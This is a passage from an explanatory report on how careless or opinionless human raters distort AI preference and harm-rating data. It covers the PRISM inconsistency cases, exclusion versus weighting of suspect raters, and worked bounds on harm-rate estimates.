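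The result may not apply to other conditions either. Zorowitz and colleagues warn that people with severe attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or acute mania may give answers indistinguishable from careless ones.

### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

Some raters may contradict themselves because they have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues think this explains much of the inconsistency in preference data. They draw on research from the 1960s, which found only weak correlations between people's answers to the same political questions at different times. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so their answers may change when something else comes to mind.

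Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in AI ratings and found 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave exactly the same prompt and reply, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | 36.5 | A correct answer about geocaching, scored 89 and 15 |
| Opinion constructed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
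| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled opinion | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers assigned these categories by judging the content, without evidence of what the raters were thinking. When they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the different scores, they usually recorded "no opinion". All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into that category, along with seven of the eight factual ones. None of the 18 cases of other kinds did. The average score gap is similar across the three larger categories, so it did little to separate them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

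Many of the "no opinion" cases could also be inattention. The researchers suspected that someone hadn't read a reply mainly when an obvious failure got a decent score. They would have no such reason to suspect a person who skimmed a perfectly good reply to "Hello". The four artefacts therefore don't show how many cases came from inattention. The 44 cases also don't show how common any category is among ratings in general, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps.

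Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently. But any inconsistency in PluriHarms must come from people who passed the checks, because Li and colleagues had already removed everyone who failed one. For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues don't compare people who passed with people who failed. Passing also doesn't prove sustained attention, since people who skip half of the prompts sometimes pass.

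They also argue that inconsistency depends on the content and wording of prompts, which random clicking alone can't explain. This argument is stronger, and the similar pairs of PluriHarms prompts support it. But content can affect attention too. A person with no opinion about greetings has little reason to read the twentieth one carefully, so the two causes may often occur together.

Whether a worker was not reading or just had no view about greetings matters mainly for judging their other ratings, since their score for a greeting is uninformative either way. If they weren't reading, their score for a bomb recipe is suspect too, but if they only lacked a view about greetings, that score may be good and excluding them would waste it.

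Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting people answer "unsure" or "cannot judge", which could reduce the confusion by giving attentive people without an opinion an honest alternative to picking a number. They also suggest leaving greetings out of preference data, or asking only whether the reply to a greeting is acceptable.

### Fixing rules and comparing results

The simplest safeguard is to choose the exclusion rules before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer who hopes for a low harm rate could try several rules and keep the one that gives the lowest rate, perhaps without realising that this biases the result. If five rules gave five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 23%. Tests on overlapping data are related, so the real chance would be lower, but usually still above 5%.

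The rules should specify how many checks a person may fail, any time limit, and whether the developer will discard all of that person's ratings or only the later ones. If reviewers make the final decision, they should not know which model produced the outputs.

The developer can then report the results with and without the excluded raters, as Zorowitz and colleagues recommend for anyone who doesn't want to rely on exclusion alone. Olamijuwon cites a study by Gummer and colleagues in which the conclusions from each of the four statistical models were the same with or without inattentive respondents. Similar results are reassuring only if the checks catch most careless raters, because careless raters who pass the checks are included in both analyses.

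If filtering changes the results, as it did for some PluriHarms harm labels, the difference doesn't show which version is right. The developer can check how the excluded people rated obvious cases. If they flagged pancake recipes as harmful, they were probably careless. If they rated the obvious cases like everyone else and differed only on the jokes, excluding them probably removed a real opinion. Zorowitz and colleagues also suggest a milder rule that removes only people who fail several different screens.

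### Weighting instead of removing

Weighting keeps suspect raters' ratings but counts them less. For reward models, Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each rater's contribution to the training error by a reliability score.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters pass a check and 20 fail. Four of those who pass are careless, as are 10 of those who fail, and careless raters flag half of all items at random. The developer could weight each rater by the probability that they were attentive, which is 0.95 for those who passed and 0.5 for those who failed.

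The table compares the options for two questions: how often a model causes a rare harm that every attentive rater recognises, and how many attentive raters consider a certain joke harmful. For the second question, suppose the hardest case, in which the only attentive raters who object to the joke are the ten who failed the check.

| Treatment | Measured rate of the rare harm (true rate 2%) | Share calling the joke harmful (true share 11.6%) |
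|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone equally | 8.7% | 17.0% |
| Weight by chance of attention | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| Remove everyone who failed | 4.4% | 2.5% |

Removing suspect raters works best for the rare harm but almost eliminates the objection to the joke. Weighting them comes close to the true share for the joke, but only because some random flags make up for the real objections it undercounts. A developer could reasonably remove suspect raters when estimating rare, obvious harms and weight them when studying opinions, as long as the plan specifies this in advance.

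### Bounding the result

No screen identifies every careless rater, so the developer can also calculate how much the remaining carelessness could affect the estimated harm rate. The earlier correction gives the true rate as (*o* − *cg*) ÷ (1 − *c*), where *o* is the observed rate, *c* is the share of ratings that are careless, and *g* is the chance that a careless rater answers "harmful". The developer tries the whole plausible range of *c* and *g*. For example, the observed rate might be 5%, with at most 8% of ratings careless and careless raters answering "harmful" between 0% and 50% of the time.

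- The true rate is lowest if 8% are careless and answer "harmful" half the time: (5% − 4%) ÷ 0.92 = 1.1%.
- It is highest if 8% are careless and never answer "harmful": 5% ÷ 0.92 = 5.4%.

The true rate therefore lies between 1.1% and 5.4%, before allowing for chance. With 1,000 independent ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is about 3.6% to 6.4%. Putting those limits into the formula widens the range for the true rate to between 0% and 6.9%. The developer could fairly claim that the harm rate is below 10%, but not that it is above 1%.

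Bounds can also show whether carelessness could reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model has an observed rate of 8%, ignoring chance variation. If carelessness is the same for both models, the second model's true rate is 3 to 3.3 percentage points higher, so it is more harmful. If *c* and *g* can differ between the models within the same limits, its true rate could be anywhere from 7.6 points higher to 1.1 points lower than the first model's.

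When the range is that wide, it helps to calculate how much carelessness would explain the whole gap. If both models were harmful 5% of the time and all the first model's ratings were attentive, 6.7% of the second model's ratings would have to be random clicks for it to appear harmful 8% of the time. The developer can then compare that 6.7% with how often the second model's raters failed attention checks.
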